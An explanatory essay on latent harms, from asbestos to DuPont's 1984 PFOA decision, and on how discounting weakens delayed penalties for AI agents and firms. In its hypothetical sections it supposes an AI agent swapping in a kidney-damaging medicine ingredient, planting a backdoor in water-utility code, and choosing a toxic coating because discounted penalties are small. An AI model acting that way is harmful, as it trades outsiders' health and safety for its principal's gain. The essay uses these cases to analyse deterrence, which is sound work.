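# Delayed and latent harms and the discounting of expected penalties by AI agents

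## Latent harms and expected penalties

A latent harm is one that exists or is developing but does not show until long after the act that caused it. The best-known example is mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Nearly all cases are caused by asbestos, a fibrous mineral once used heavily in building and shipbuilding. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, counts the deaths every year. Its *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025) reports 2,218 deaths in 2023 and attributes most present-day deaths to asbestos that industry used between 1950 and 1980. The disease often kills within twelve months of the first symptoms.

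Latency is the time between an act and the appearance of the harm it caused. For mesothelioma, the Health and Safety Executive gives a typical latency of at least 30 years. In *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*, Huh, Chae and colleagues (2022) measured the time from first exposure to diagnosis for 923 South Korean patients. The mean was 33.7 years and the standard deviation 13.8, which puts roughly two patients in three between 20 and 48 years. Only four had a latency under ten years. *The Italian Experience in the Development of Mesothelioma Registries* gives a higher figure for Italy, a median of more than 40 years, with the warning that it is extremely hard to establish when a patient's exposure began.

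A penalty for such a harm comes late, if at all, so it is hard to make people take it into account when they decide. Suppose a manager ordered asbestos board in 1965 and a carpenter first cut it that year. At the average time from first exposure to diagnosis in Korea, the carpenter would be diagnosed around 1999, and any lawsuit would come later still. The threat of that lawsuit could have changed the order only if the manager cared in 1965 about a payment at least 34 years away. By then, the company might no longer exist, and the carpenter might have missed the deadline for suing or be unable to prove whose board it was.

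Heinzerling (2001), in *The Temporal Dimension in Environmental Law*, notes that such a disease is under way long before doctors can detect it, so detection comes too late to prevent it. She adds that the longer the gap, the less likely it is that the people who profited from the risk will still be around to suffer the consequences. A long gap also makes it hard to learn by trial and error, because the harm appears decades after the decision that caused it. Asbestos is still on sale. *Review of Registries, Databases and Biobanks for Surveillance and Research on Mesothelioma* (Prabhakaran, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) puts world production at 960,000 tonnes in 2025, down from about 5 million in 1975. If the Korean average holds, people who fall ill after first being exposed in 2025 will do so, on average, in about 2059.

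AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision, have begun to make decisions that people like that manager used to make. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) mentions agents that do market research, create product prototypes and make purchases. Each acts for a principal, the person or company that set it to work. Whether a penalty due in decades can keep such an agent from doing harm depends on how much weight the agent gives the penalty, after discounting, when it acts.

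### When a penalty deters

In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that the person deciding on the activity does not pay. The carpenter's cancer was an externality of the manager's order. Tort law, which lets people sue for compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts, is one way to make the decision-maker pay. Under negligence, the usual rule, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm no matter how careful they were.

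American courts have a rough formula for reasonable care called the Learned Hand test. Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a defendant is liable under this test only when preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

The matching rule for the wrongdoer comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 article "Crime and Punishment" treated offending as a choice like any other. A self-interested actor breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If *g* is the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance of paying, the actor goes ahead when

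*g* > *p* × *F*

Becker wrote the condition in terms of utility, the value an actor places on an outcome, to allow for people who dislike or enjoy risk. The simple version holds for an actor that judges a gamble by its average payoff in dollars. A 10% chance of a $100,000 fine deters such an actor as much as a certain fine of $10,000. In principle, a legislature can therefore make up for poor enforcement with heavier penalties, at least until the penalty exceeds what the offender owns.

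The simple rule leaves out when a penalty is paid, which matters a great deal for latent harms. Here, the expected penalty is what a penalty is worth to the decision-maker at the time of acting, calculated by multiplying its size by the chance of paying it and discounting the result for delay.

Herbosch applies the same reasoning to the companies behind AI agents. A firm may decide not to spend more on safety if it expects liability claims to cost less. He grants that firms also weigh ethics and reputation, and treats the calculation as a baseline. That baseline seems right for people and firms, who rarely work through the full calculation, but an AI agent instructed to cut costs could do so every time.

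### Who can pay for what an agent does

An AI agent cannot legally own property or be a defendant, so at present a penalty for its act has to fall on a person or a company. Herbosch considers the developer of the underlying model the natural choice in most cases, because developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through their prices. The penalty could also fall on the principal, the person or company using the agent. Herbosch thinks a user's responsibility should grow with their ability to understand the risk, and that a doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should answer for the result.

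*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that vicarious liability, under which one party answers for another's wrong, as employers do for employees, is a poor fit for harms caused by AI. Suppose an agent told to buy party supplies joins an unrelated conversation and defrauds a stranger. Employers are not normally liable for what employees do outside their work, so the victim may have nobody to sue on this basis. Or suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe because the developer gave it access to a faulty database. The model may have acted reasonably given the information it had, so there may be no wrong for the developer to answer for. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer took reasonable care in building and releasing the model, not whether the model acted reasonably.

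*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that penalties on humans are necessary but will not be enough. An agent makes countless decisions that no human reviews, and its goals come from a mixture of training, prompts and circumstances that nobody fully controls. A principal who checked every step would lose the benefit of delegating to an agent. Some harms will therefore be ones that no human could reasonably have prevented, and penalizing humans will not prevent them. The paper compares relying only on such penalties to a legal system in which, after a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, the victims' families could sue Wal-Mart but nobody could take legal action against the employee.

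One proposed remedy is to give AI agents incentives of their own. A sanction can work if the agent has a goal, the sanction makes that goal harder to reach, and the agent knows this. The agent doesn't have to be conscious or feel fear. The sanction must also reach the right agent, which is difficult when a program can copy itself many times for a short task and then disappear.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Digital keys would show which acts count as the A-corp's, and a public registry would tie each A-corp to identifiable owners. AI agents need money and computing power to get anything done, and they would hold both through the A-corp, so a court award against it would deplete those resources. Arbel and colleagues therefore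 expect the agents in charge to take precautions even if none of them cares about the law as such. Owners would normally lose no more than their stake, but courts could hold them liable for more if, for instance, they had put in too little capital or had ordered the wrongdoing.

Many legal scholars would keep liability with humans. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote as a leading proponent of this view, says the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause injuries. Lynn LoPucki, whom they also cite, goes further and would ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. Herbosch thinks today's agents are similar enough to ordinary products that existing law could cover them with some adjustment.

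The two camps are closer than their labels make them sound. The A-corp proposal keeps human liability in place, and Herbosch accepts that more capable agents may one day require more attention to the agent's own behaviour. They disagree mostly about an empirical question, which is how often an agent will cause harm that no developer or principal could reasonably have prevented.

Shifting the penalty for a latent harm from one payer to another does not solve the main problem, which is the delay before the penalty arrives. An A-corp gives a court something to seize only if it still exists and has assets when the illness appears. The threat of seizure deters only if the agent running the A-corp cares, when it acts, about what happens to those assets decades later. Penalizing a human principal has the same problem if that person is focused on this year's results.

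### Latent harms an AI agent could cause

Capable AI agents are too new to have caused harms that take as long to appear as those of asbestos, so the cases here are hypothetical. An agent told to make a medicine more cheaply might replace a stabilising ingredient with one that passes every short trial but slowly damages the kidneys. As with asbestos, the harm would emerge long after the decision that caused it, but an AI agent would have made that decision instead of a manager.

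In software, a similar delayed harm could emerge sooner. An agent that writes control code for a water company might plant a backdoor that nobody uses for six years. Serious flaws can go unnoticed in widely used software. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic that one of its models had found thousands of them across every major operating system and web browser, though nothing suggests that AI agents planted them.

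Slow psychological injury is the latent harm closest to a documented case. Families have sued OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, and Ramakrishnan describes chatbot-induced suicide as the kind of harm that foundation models have allegedly caused. Those suits concern injuries that have already come to light. Latent injuries remain hypothetical, such as a companion program leaving a child unable to form friendships as an adult. Lawsuits over them would also face an extra obstacle, because American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen that duty for AI developers.

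### The cheaper coating

A made-up case with round numbers shows what a penalty has to achieve. An AI agent buys materials for a manufacturer, its principal. It can save the manufacturer $1 million now by choosing a cheaper coating. The coating exposes 1,000 people to a toxic substance, and each of them has a 2% chance of an illness in year 20 that does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is

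1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million

Each person is unlikely to get the illness, but at least one of the 1,000 almost certainly will. If the risks are independent, the chance that all of them escape is about two in a billion, and there will usually be between 11 and 29 victims, whom nobody can identify in year 0.

Suppose the agent has the data on the risk, cares only about its principal's money, and gives equal weight to a dollar lost and a dollar gained. With no penalty, it picks the cheaper coating, which leaves its principal $1 million better off. If the principal must pay $20 million for that choice, immediately and with certainty, the cheaper coating leaves the principal $19 million worse off, so the agent doesn't pick it. This removes the externality, because the principal, who would have kept the saving, now has to pay for the whole expected harm.

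The choice between negligence and strict liability makes no difference here. The precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so the purchase is clearly negligent under the Learned Hand test, and under strict liability the principal would pay even without negligence. It also does not matter whether the manufacturer or an A-corp pays, as long as the same party gets the saving and the agent counts that party's losses.

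The break-even probability is the chance of paying the penalty at which harming and taking precautions cost the decision-maker the same. By Becker's rule, this is the *p* at which *p* × $20 million equals $1 million, or 5%. If payment were immediate, the agent would buy the safer coating as long as the probability of paying exceeded 5%. But the illnesses do not appear until year 20, and a principal that pays only after they appear can use its $20 million until then.

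## How delay shrinks a penalty

Money that a company owes in 20 years costs it less than money it owes today, because it can invest the sum in the meantime. At 3% a year, $100 grows to $103 after one year and $106.09 after two, since the second year's interest accrues on the first year's interest as well. After *T* years at a yearly rate *r*, each dollar has grown to (1 + *r*)^*T* dollars. Dividing a later payment by that number gives its present value, the amount the company would have to set aside today to meet it. For a penalty *S* due in *T* years,

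present value = *S* / (1 + *r*)^*T*

The manufacturer in the coating example owes $20 million in year 20. A dollar invested at 3% grows to about $1.81 by then, so the penalty is worth $11.1 million when the agent chooses. At 10%, it is worth $2.97 million. Both figures exceed the $1 million saving, so an agent that is sure its principal will pay still buys the safer coating. The cheaper coating becomes the better deal only at discount rates above about 16.2%.

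| Discount rate | $20 million due in year 20 | $20 million due in year 34 | Break-even probability, payment in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $20 million | 5% |
| 3% | $11.1 million | $7.3 million | 9% |
| 7% | $5.2 million | $2.0 million | 19% |
| 10% | $2.97 million | $0.78 million | 34% |
| 20% | $0.52 million | $0.04 million | none: harming pays even if the penalty is certain |

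Delay removes most of the margin for error, though. Without discounting, a 5% chance of paying made the agent indifferent. At a 10% discount rate, it takes a 34% chance, so anything else that makes payment less likely matters far more. A longer latency also has a large effect, because *T* is an exponent. With a delay of 34 years, roughly the Korean average for mesothelioma, the penalty discounted at 10% is worth less than the saving, so the agent picks the cheaper coating even if payment is certain.

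This is exponential discounting, in which each further year of delay removes the same fraction of the value. Economists who want to describe a strong pull towards the immediate present often use hyperbolic discounting instead:

present value = *S* / (1 + *kT*)

Here *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 per year, the first year of delay halves a penalty, but the twenty-first reduces what remains by less than 5%. A decision-maker who discounts this way can change its mind without learning anything new. Suppose the agent has to say today which coating it will buy a year from now. The $1 million saving is one year away and discounted to $500,000, while the penalty is 21 years away and discounted to $909,000, so the agent plans to buy the safer coating. A year later, the saving is immediate and counts in full, while the penalty is 20 years away and discounted to $952,000, so the agent buys the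 cheaper coating. Economists call this a preference reversal, and it makes a hyperbolic agent's plans a poor guide to what it will do. It cannot happen under exponential discounting at a constant rate, because waiting a year raises both values by the same proportion.

### When discounting distorts the choice

A penalty's smaller present value does not by itself mean too little deterrence, because discounting can shrink the harm as well. The illnesses occur in year 20, and if society discounts them at 3%, their expected harm is worth $11.1 million in year 0. A manufacturer that discounts at 3% and is certain to pay in year 20 faces a penalty worth the same amount. It will pay for any precaution that costs less than $11.1 million and refuse any that costs more, as society would want given the same figures.

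Polinsky and Riskind (2017), in *Deterrence and the Optimal Use of Prison, Parole, and Probation*, reach a similar result for criminal sentences. When offenders and the state discount at the same rate, the state gains nothing by putting the harsher part of a sentence first. Punishing early deters more, but the state also bears the cost early, and the two effects cancel. The arithmetic is the same, although their model weighs deterrence against the cost of punishing and doesn't include a victim's illness.

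The distortion begins when the private discount rate is higher than the social rate. If society discounts at 3% and the manufacturer at 10%, the manufacturer refuses every precaution that costs between $2.97 million and $11.1 million, although each is worth taking. The safer coating costs only $1 million more, so the agent chooses correctly at both rates. If it cost $5 million more, the agent would choose wrongly at 10%. Polinsky and Riskind cite estimates of 3.5% to 7% for public discount rates and 30% or more for criminals' rates.

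A lag between harm and payment also makes the penalty worth less than the harm, even when both are discounted at the same rate. If the victims fall ill in year 20 but courts make the manufacturer pay in year 25, without interest, the penalty has a present value of $9.6 million at 3%, compared with $11.1 million for the harm. Interest on the award can make up the difference. Expired claims, lost evidence and defendants who have disappeared reduce the penalty further without reducing the harm.

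This assumes that society should discount future illness and death, and people disagree about that. One argument for discounting is that people evidently prefer to put off unpleasant things, even at a cost. Listokin (2007), in *Crime and (with a lag) punishment*, points out that people pay $10 for housecleaning now when they could save the money and buy $11 worth next year. Listokin uses this to argue that people discount prison, but it applies to illness too. Most people would rather develop a cancer in 34 years than tomorrow, since they would have the healthy years in between.

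Opponents reply that people cannot invest health and earn interest on it. At a 3% discount rate, one death today counts as much as 1.8 deaths in 20 years, and at 10% it counts as much as 6.7. Preferring that one's own illness come later also does not justify imposing illness on others, least of all on people not yet born. Heinzerling has long argued against discounting lives. The case for discounting seems strongest when the exposed person is already alive and gets the healthy years before the illness. Even then, it supports using the victim's own discount rate, which may differ from the return a manufacturer earns on its investments.

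The dispute affects the size of the shortfall. If society does not discount the illnesses, their expected harm is valued at $20 million in year 0, and a $20 million penalty in year 20 has a lower present value than that for any firm with a positive discount rate.

### Longer sentences, surer penalties and slow courts

Economists developed much of the theory of delayed penalties by studying prison, where the punishment itself takes years. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, asked whether lengthening a sentence deters more than raising the chance of serving it by the same percentage. For this part of the argument, they assumed that every year in prison is equally unpleasant and discounted each year separately. At an annual discount rate of 10%, doubling the chance of serving a 5-year sentence doubles the expected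 discounted penalty, while doubling the sentence to 10 years raises it by only 62%, because the extra years come last.

The difference is larger for more impatient offenders. In another of their examples, an offender who discounts the future at 25% a year faces a 50% chance of 10 years in prison. Lengthening the sentence by a fifth, to 12 years, raises the expected penalty by about 4%, while increasing the chance of prison by a fifth, to 60%, raises it by 20%.

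Long sentences can therefore be poor value when offenders discount faster than the state does. Polinsky and Shavell consider offenders who discount at 40% and a state that discounts at 5%. If the state lengthens a 4-year sentence to 5 years, it can lower the chance of imprisonment from 30% to about 27% and deter just as much. Without discounting, it could lower the chance to 24%. The expected cost of prison rises from $33,509 to $37,177 per offender, so the state saves money overall only if it cuts the cost of catching people by more than this increase.

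A fine paid in one sum is different, because doubling a fine due in year 20 doubles its present value, and so does doubling the chance of paying it. For a firm that judges gambles by their average payoff, size and probability remain interchangeable at any discount rate, as in Becker's rule. Polinsky and Shavell's reason for preferring more certain penalties to more severe ones therefore applies only to corporate penalties that stretch over years, such as a long ban from a market. A single late fine can still be too small, but increasing it works as well as making it more certain, as long as the firm can pay.

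Polinsky and Shavell consider sentences that begin at once, while Listokin considers the wait before punishment starts. If a criminal can borrow at 10%, a $10 fine today is as severe as an $11 fine next year. Likewise, someone who begins a five-year sentence soon after the crime receives a harsher punishment than someone who begins the same sentence two years later. At a 10% discount rate, the later sentence is about 17% less severe when valued at the time of the crime. Listokin's main concern is fairness between the two offenders. He proposes longer sentences after long waits and shorter ones after short waits, so that the average stays about the same. For fines, he compares the adjustment to the interest that courts add to civil awards.

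This reasoning applies to firms more easily than the reasoning about sentence length, because a fine has a due date and market interest rates measure the value of paying later. Listokin also cites Judge Richard Posner's observation that slow trials hurt defendants held in jail and help those free on bail. A company waiting for a ruling on a toxic-injury claim is like the defendant on bail, because it can use its money until then.

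### How people respond to delayed penalties

People may not discount penalties the way the formulas assume, so researchers have looked for cases in which the length or timing of a punishment changed for reasons unrelated to the offender. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, Lee and McCrary (2009) used the change at age 18 in Florida, when new crimes normally start going to adult court instead of juvenile court. They followed 64,073 people whom police had arrested before the age of 17. For those arrested again, the expected time in custody rose by roughly 230% at 18.

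If these teenagers had cared much about the later months of a sentence, serious crime should have dropped sharply on the birthday. But the odds of arrest fell by only 1.8%, a change too small to distinguish from zero, and the data ruled out a fall of 11% or more. Lee and McCrary's model of offenders who discount at about 5% a year predicted a fall of about 94% under their main assumptions.

Lee and McCrary conclude that young offenders have very short time horizons, but impatience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To get their model to predict even an 11% fall by changing only the discount rate, they had to assume that a penalty loses 29% of its weight with each day of delay. They acknowledge that some of the teenagers may not have known how much harsher the adult courts were, and they note that many people arrested in Florida test positive for drugs. A company with lawyers and accountants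 differs from these offenders in almost every relevant way, so the study provides little evidence about how firms treat a late fine.

*Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) uses a mass pardon in Italy to study older offenders who had good reason to know the rules. In 2006, Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners who had less than three years left to serve. Any of them who committed another serious crime would have to serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could have different amounts of time added because they had entered prison on different dates.

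People would serve the added time after the new sentence, so it should deter them less when the new sentence is long. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used the length of the original sentence as a guide to the length of the new one. Among people with original sentences under a year, each month of added time cut reoffending within 17 months by 1.46 percentage points. The reduction was 0.50 points for sentences of one to two years and close to zero for sentences over six years.

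They estimated a yearly discount factor of 0.74 from this pattern, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.83. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a penalty keeps after a year's delay, so 0.74 corresponds to a discount rate of about 35%. The estimate depends on each year in prison being equally unpleasant. If prisoners get used to prison, the later years would deter less for that reason too, and the estimate would overstate impatience. Mastrobuoni and Rivers also tried the hyperbolic formula, which fitted the data less well than the exponential one, though they had few very short sentences to test it on.

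At a discount factor of 0.74, the manufacturer's $20 million penalty in year 20 would be worth about $48,000. Even at 0.83, the top of the interval, it would be worth under $500,000, and the agent would buy the cheaper coating. But people convicted of organising prostitution had an estimated factor of 0.92, against 0.72 for everyone else, and Mastrobuoni and Rivers remark that such crimes involve running a business. At 0.92, the penalty would be worth $3.8 million, enough to deter the agent.

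Unlike a prisoner, a firm can also borrow, which gives it a reason to be more patient. Suppose the manufacturer borrows $1 million for the safer coating at 8% and repays the loan in year 20. It would then owe about $4.7 million, far less than the $20 million penalty it avoids. A firm that discounted the penalty at 35% would reject the coating and leave its owners worse off. Its managers might still reject it if they expected to leave before year 20.

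Evidence on fines themselves covers much shorter delays. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied speeding tickets in a Czech town, where company cars were among those fined. Early backlogs delayed some tickets by up to three months, and the researchers later arranged for officials to process tickets in random order. Receiving a ticket cut speeding by more than a third, and late tickets reduced it about as much as prompt ones. But owners were 7% to 9% less likely to pay on time when a ticket went out four or more weeks after the offence. Dušek and Traxler suspect that a slow ticket makes the authority look unlikely to enforce payment. At a 10% discount rate, a three-month wait takes only about 2% off a fine, so the result doesn't show that firms ignore delay.

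*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which 296 people guessed which card a computer had drawn. Four times in 28 rounds, players could cheat by looking at the card. Cheating took money from a charity and carried a 25% chance of a fine and a one-round suspension. The researchers varied when players learned whether they had been caught and when the punishment followed.

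People took 38.2% of their chances to cheat when they learned promptly whether they would be punished and any punishment followed straight away. When they learned promptly but the punishment was delayed, cheating rose to 53.2%, as discounting would predict. When they learned late and the punishment followed straight away, they cheated at 50.4% of their chances. But when they learned late and the punishment came later still, cheating fell to 37.5%, although this was the longest total delay. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that dread of an unresolved threat may have deterred people, though they found that neither ordinary discounting nor the standard theory of dread fits all four figures. They also note that people generally discount losses less than gains.

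The delays in this experiment lasted a few rounds of a 45-minute session, and all players settled in cash at the end, so they earned no interest by postponing a fine. A company can earn decades of interest before paying a penalty for a latent harm. The company itself does not feel dread, although its managers may.

None of these studies measures the rate at which a firm discounts a liability that is decades away. Evidence of that rate has to come from firms' own decisions, such as DuPont's 1984 choice to keep emitting PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon.

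## DuPont's 1984 decision to keep emitting PFOA

DuPont used PFOA at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013. The chemical stabilises the reaction that produces Teflon. It does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. Lawsuits by people living near the plant later forced DuPont to hand over thousands of internal documents. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used these documents to work out what the May 1984 decision to keep emitting PFOA was worth to the company, given the penalties that followed decades later.

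### What the executives knew

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978, a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in plant workers, and a year later DuPont's laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. In 1981, its supplier, 3M, passed on a study in which rat fetuses exposed to PFOA developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical, and two had defects of the same kind. The company moved female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

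In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant. *C-8 in Off-Plant Water Systems* (1984), a set of company charts, reports detectable levels of PFOA in two public water systems downstream. Executives met in Wilmington, Delaware, on 22 May to decide how to respond. According to Shapira and Zingales, they could stop using PFOA, keep using it but install equipment to reduce emissions, or keep using it without the equipment. DuPont chose the third option. EWG, an American environmental campaign group, puts the plant's emissions at 37,000 pounds in 1984 and 86,806 pounds in 1999 (EWG 2003).

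The people at the meeting heard a milder account of PFOA's risks than they would have found in the company's files. Schmid's confidential memo, *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984), reported a consensus that C-8, DuPont's name for PFOA, posed no health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure. According to the attached charts, it caused neither birth defects nor cancer, but had a half-life of two years in human blood. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that damaging findings were held in separate parts of the company, and that the documents do not clearly show executives choosing to hurt anyone.

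Schmid's memo shows that the executives were considering penalties. Schmid wrote that corporate image and corporate liability would decide the matter, and the June charts list lawsuits and bad press as risks. The executives counted only the extra liability from 1984 onward, because DuPont was "already liable for the past 32 years of operation". This is the right calculation for anyone trying to maximise profit, since no decision in 1984 could undo the earlier emissions.

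### The cost of each option

DuPont's managers thought that replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of profit a year at risk. Shapira and Zingales value those profits at about $1.1 billion in 1984. Reducing emissions with an incinerator would have been far cheaper, at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They value those costs at $18.8 million, which matches running the incinerator indefinitely. If DuPont had closed it in 2013, the total would have been about $15 million.

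To estimate the harm, Shapira and Zingales considered 70,000 people in the six most exposed water districts and six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA. They assumed, for instance, 21 extra cases of kidney cancer and 140 of thyroid disease each year. They added the cost of treatment to the value of the lives lost, at $3.6 million per life in 1984 dollars. The discounted total was $369 million. They call this estimate very conservative because it leaves out environmental damage, people living elsewhere and any illness after 2013.

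The estimate includes some harm that the incinerator could not have prevented. It counts extra illness from 1984 onwards, and some of the early cases must have come from emissions before the meeting. The incinerator would also have treated only the exhaust from the plant's dryers. Schmid's charts show yearly emissions of 16,000 pounds to water, 16,000 to air and 5,000 in products, and DuPont had a separate plan to reduce the discharges to water. Even if the incinerator had prevented only half of the estimated harm, it would have prevented about $185 million of harm at a cost of $18.8 million.

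### What the penalties were worth in 1984

To find the break-even probability, Shapira and Zingales assume that DuPont foresaw exactly how much it would pay if caught, and when, and that the incinerator would have saved it the whole amount. They leave out any loss of reputation at this stage. The penalties they count fall almost entirely in two years:

- In 2005, DuPont paid or promised about $474 million. This comprised $107 million to settle a class action over drinking water, about $350 million for health studies and medical monitoring, and $16.5 million to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for withholding information.
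- In 2017, it agreed to pay about $670 million to settle some 3,500 claims by people who had fallen ill.

They discount these sums at 9.8%, the return on short-term US government debt in 1984:

$474 million / 1.098^21 + $670 million / 1.098^33 ≈ $66 million + $31 million = $97 million

Shapira and Zingales round this to $100 million. Dividing the incinerator's $18.8 million cost by the discounted penalties gives a break-even probability of about 19%. If the executives thought DuPont was less likely than that to be caught and made to pay, emitting PFOA without the incinerator was more profitable.

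The payments totaled about 60 times the cost of the incinerator, but their discounted value was only about five times that cost. The 2017 settlement was the larger of the two but makes up less than a third of the present value. In their introduction, Shapira and Zingales equate $1 billion paid in 2017 with $100 million in 1984. At a discount rate of 9.8%, $1 billion paid in 2017 would have been worth only $46 million in 1984. The present value of the two payments is about $100 million because two-fifths of the money was due in 2005.

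DuPont's $369 million of harm led to penalties worth only $97 million because the company paid long after many of the victims fell ill, and because the payments did not cover the full harm. DuPont's impatience does not explain the gap, since Shapira and Zingales use the same discount rate for the company and society. They discount the health costs at 5.6%, which is DuPont's 9.8% rate after subtracting expected inflation of 4.2%.

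The break-even probability depends heavily on the discount rate. The table keeps the cost of the incinerator at $18.8 million.

| Discount rate | 2005 payments, value in 1984 | 2017 payment, value in 1984 | Total | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $170 million | $134 million | $304 million | 6% |
| 9.8% | $66 million | $31 million | $97 million | 19% |
| 13.5% | $33 million | $10 million | $43 million | 43% |

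The highest rate is the May 1984 rate on ten-year government debt, which Shapira and Zingales give in an appendix. It arguably suits a liability due in decades better than the short-term rate they use. The choice of rate also affects the present value of the incinerator's running costs. If the incinerator ran until 2013, it would have cost about $27 million at 5% and $11 million at 13.5%, which narrows the range of break-even probabilities to 9–25%.

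The 2005 total also looks too high. Taft, the law firm that represented the residents, puts everything DuPont had paid or promised under the class settlement at over $350 million in *Settlement in Principle Announced in DuPont C-8 Personal Injury Litigation*. Adding $107 million to that probably counts the same money twice.

Much of the promised money also remains unspent. According to *Note 22. Commitments and Contingent Liabilities* in the annual accounts of Chemours, which took over DuPont's Teflon business, DuPont had to provide up to $235 million for medical monitoring. By the end of 2025, the fund had paid out about $2 million for it. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that DuPont had spent about $860,000 on tests over two and a half years and nearly $15 million on the lawyer overseeing the programme. Excluding the double-counted and unspent money reduces the 1984 value of the penalties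 to about $48 million and raises the break-even probability to roughly 39%, which strengthens the argument that polluting was profitable.

### The chance of being caught

Shapira and Zingales find it hard to imagine that the executives put the chance of being caught above 19%. Companies at the time reported little of what they knew about chemical risks. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, companies submitted 11,000, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

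They also point to four pieces of bad luck for DuPont:

- A farming family whose cattle had died found Robert Bilott through a family connection. He was a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, and he knew how to search their files.
- DuPont staff wrote candidly about PFOA in emails, not realising that the company's servers kept them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who had been exposed to a toxic substance, but were not yet ill, sue for the cost of medical tests.
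- Bilott's team used settlement money to offer residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 people took part, and the resulting study gave later claimants evidence of what had made them ill.

If the four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be 6.25%.

That calculation gives the chance of one route to a large penalty, and there were others. After a 3M employee took concerns to the regulator, 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical. Bilott identified the chemical because of that announcement, which could also have led another lawyer to DuPont. The four events were also not fully independent, since the health study depended on the settlement, which depended on the court ruling. However, a case against 3M over the same chemical stalled in Minnesota, whose courts did not recognise claims for medical tests. A chance below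 19% is plausible, but the four events are weak evidence for it, because almost any detailed history looks unlikely in hindsight.

Nobody knows what the executives believed. Schmid's memo contains no probability of punishment and no discounted penalty, and in it he calls the basis for a decision subjective. Shapira and Zingales rely on a description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue" to show that insiders expected a large penalty. But they date the description to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, and if the later date is right, it is weak evidence of what the executives expected at the 1984 meeting. The executives may have believed that low exposure was harmless and therefore expected a small penalty.

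We therefore cannot infer DuPont's discount rate from the decision. A company that discounted at 5% and estimated a 3% chance of paying would have made the same choice as one that discounted at 9.8% and estimated a 15% chance.

DuPont is a single case, known only because the company was caught. Polluters that escape detection pay nothing, so DuPont's payments probably exceed what a typical polluter in its position should have expected, which strengthens the argument. But a company that weighed a similar risk and bought the incinerator would have left no lawsuit for researchers to study, so the case cannot show how often delayed penalties fail to deter. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because standard theories predict that a respected company with a reputation for long-term thinking would be among the least likely to keep polluting.

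### Regulators and reputations

Regulators can act before anyone falls ill, so their penalties don't have to come decades late. But the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 presumed that chemicals already in use were safe. The EPA could restrict PFOA or demand tests only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and DuPont held most of that evidence. The company reported PFOA under several names. When levels near the plant exceeded its own guideline of one part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. It also hired former senior EPA officials to deal with the agency.

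DuPont also avoided producing new evidence. In 1991, its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A decision like that lowers the expected penalty by making punishment less likely and by delaying it if it comes.

Reputational damage can also come quickly, but only once people know what happened. Serious press coverage of PFOA began in 2003. Shapira and Zingales found that 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired by then. The coverage had not linked the other ten to PFOA. Among the executives named in the internal documents, only the chief medical officer appeared in press reports about the chemical. An obituary of Richard Heckert, vice chairman of the board in 1984 and later chief executive, praised his environmental record.

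The possible damage to the 19 directors' careers fell outside their planning horizon, so they would have given it no weight even at a discount rate of zero. The internal documents do not show that the board took part in the decision, but business executives faced a similar calculation, because the incinerator would have reduced profits immediately and the bad publicity came about 20 years later.

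A company's reputation can outlast its managers, but Shapira and Zingales cite research showing that companies lose little business when they harm outsiders instead of customers or investors. DuPont also moved its Teflon business into a separate company, Chemours, in 2015 and referred journalists to it. Shapira and Zingales propose reforms, including rewards for whistleblowers and interest on late awards, to bring the evidence out sooner and make delay less profitable.

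### Liabilities up to 2026

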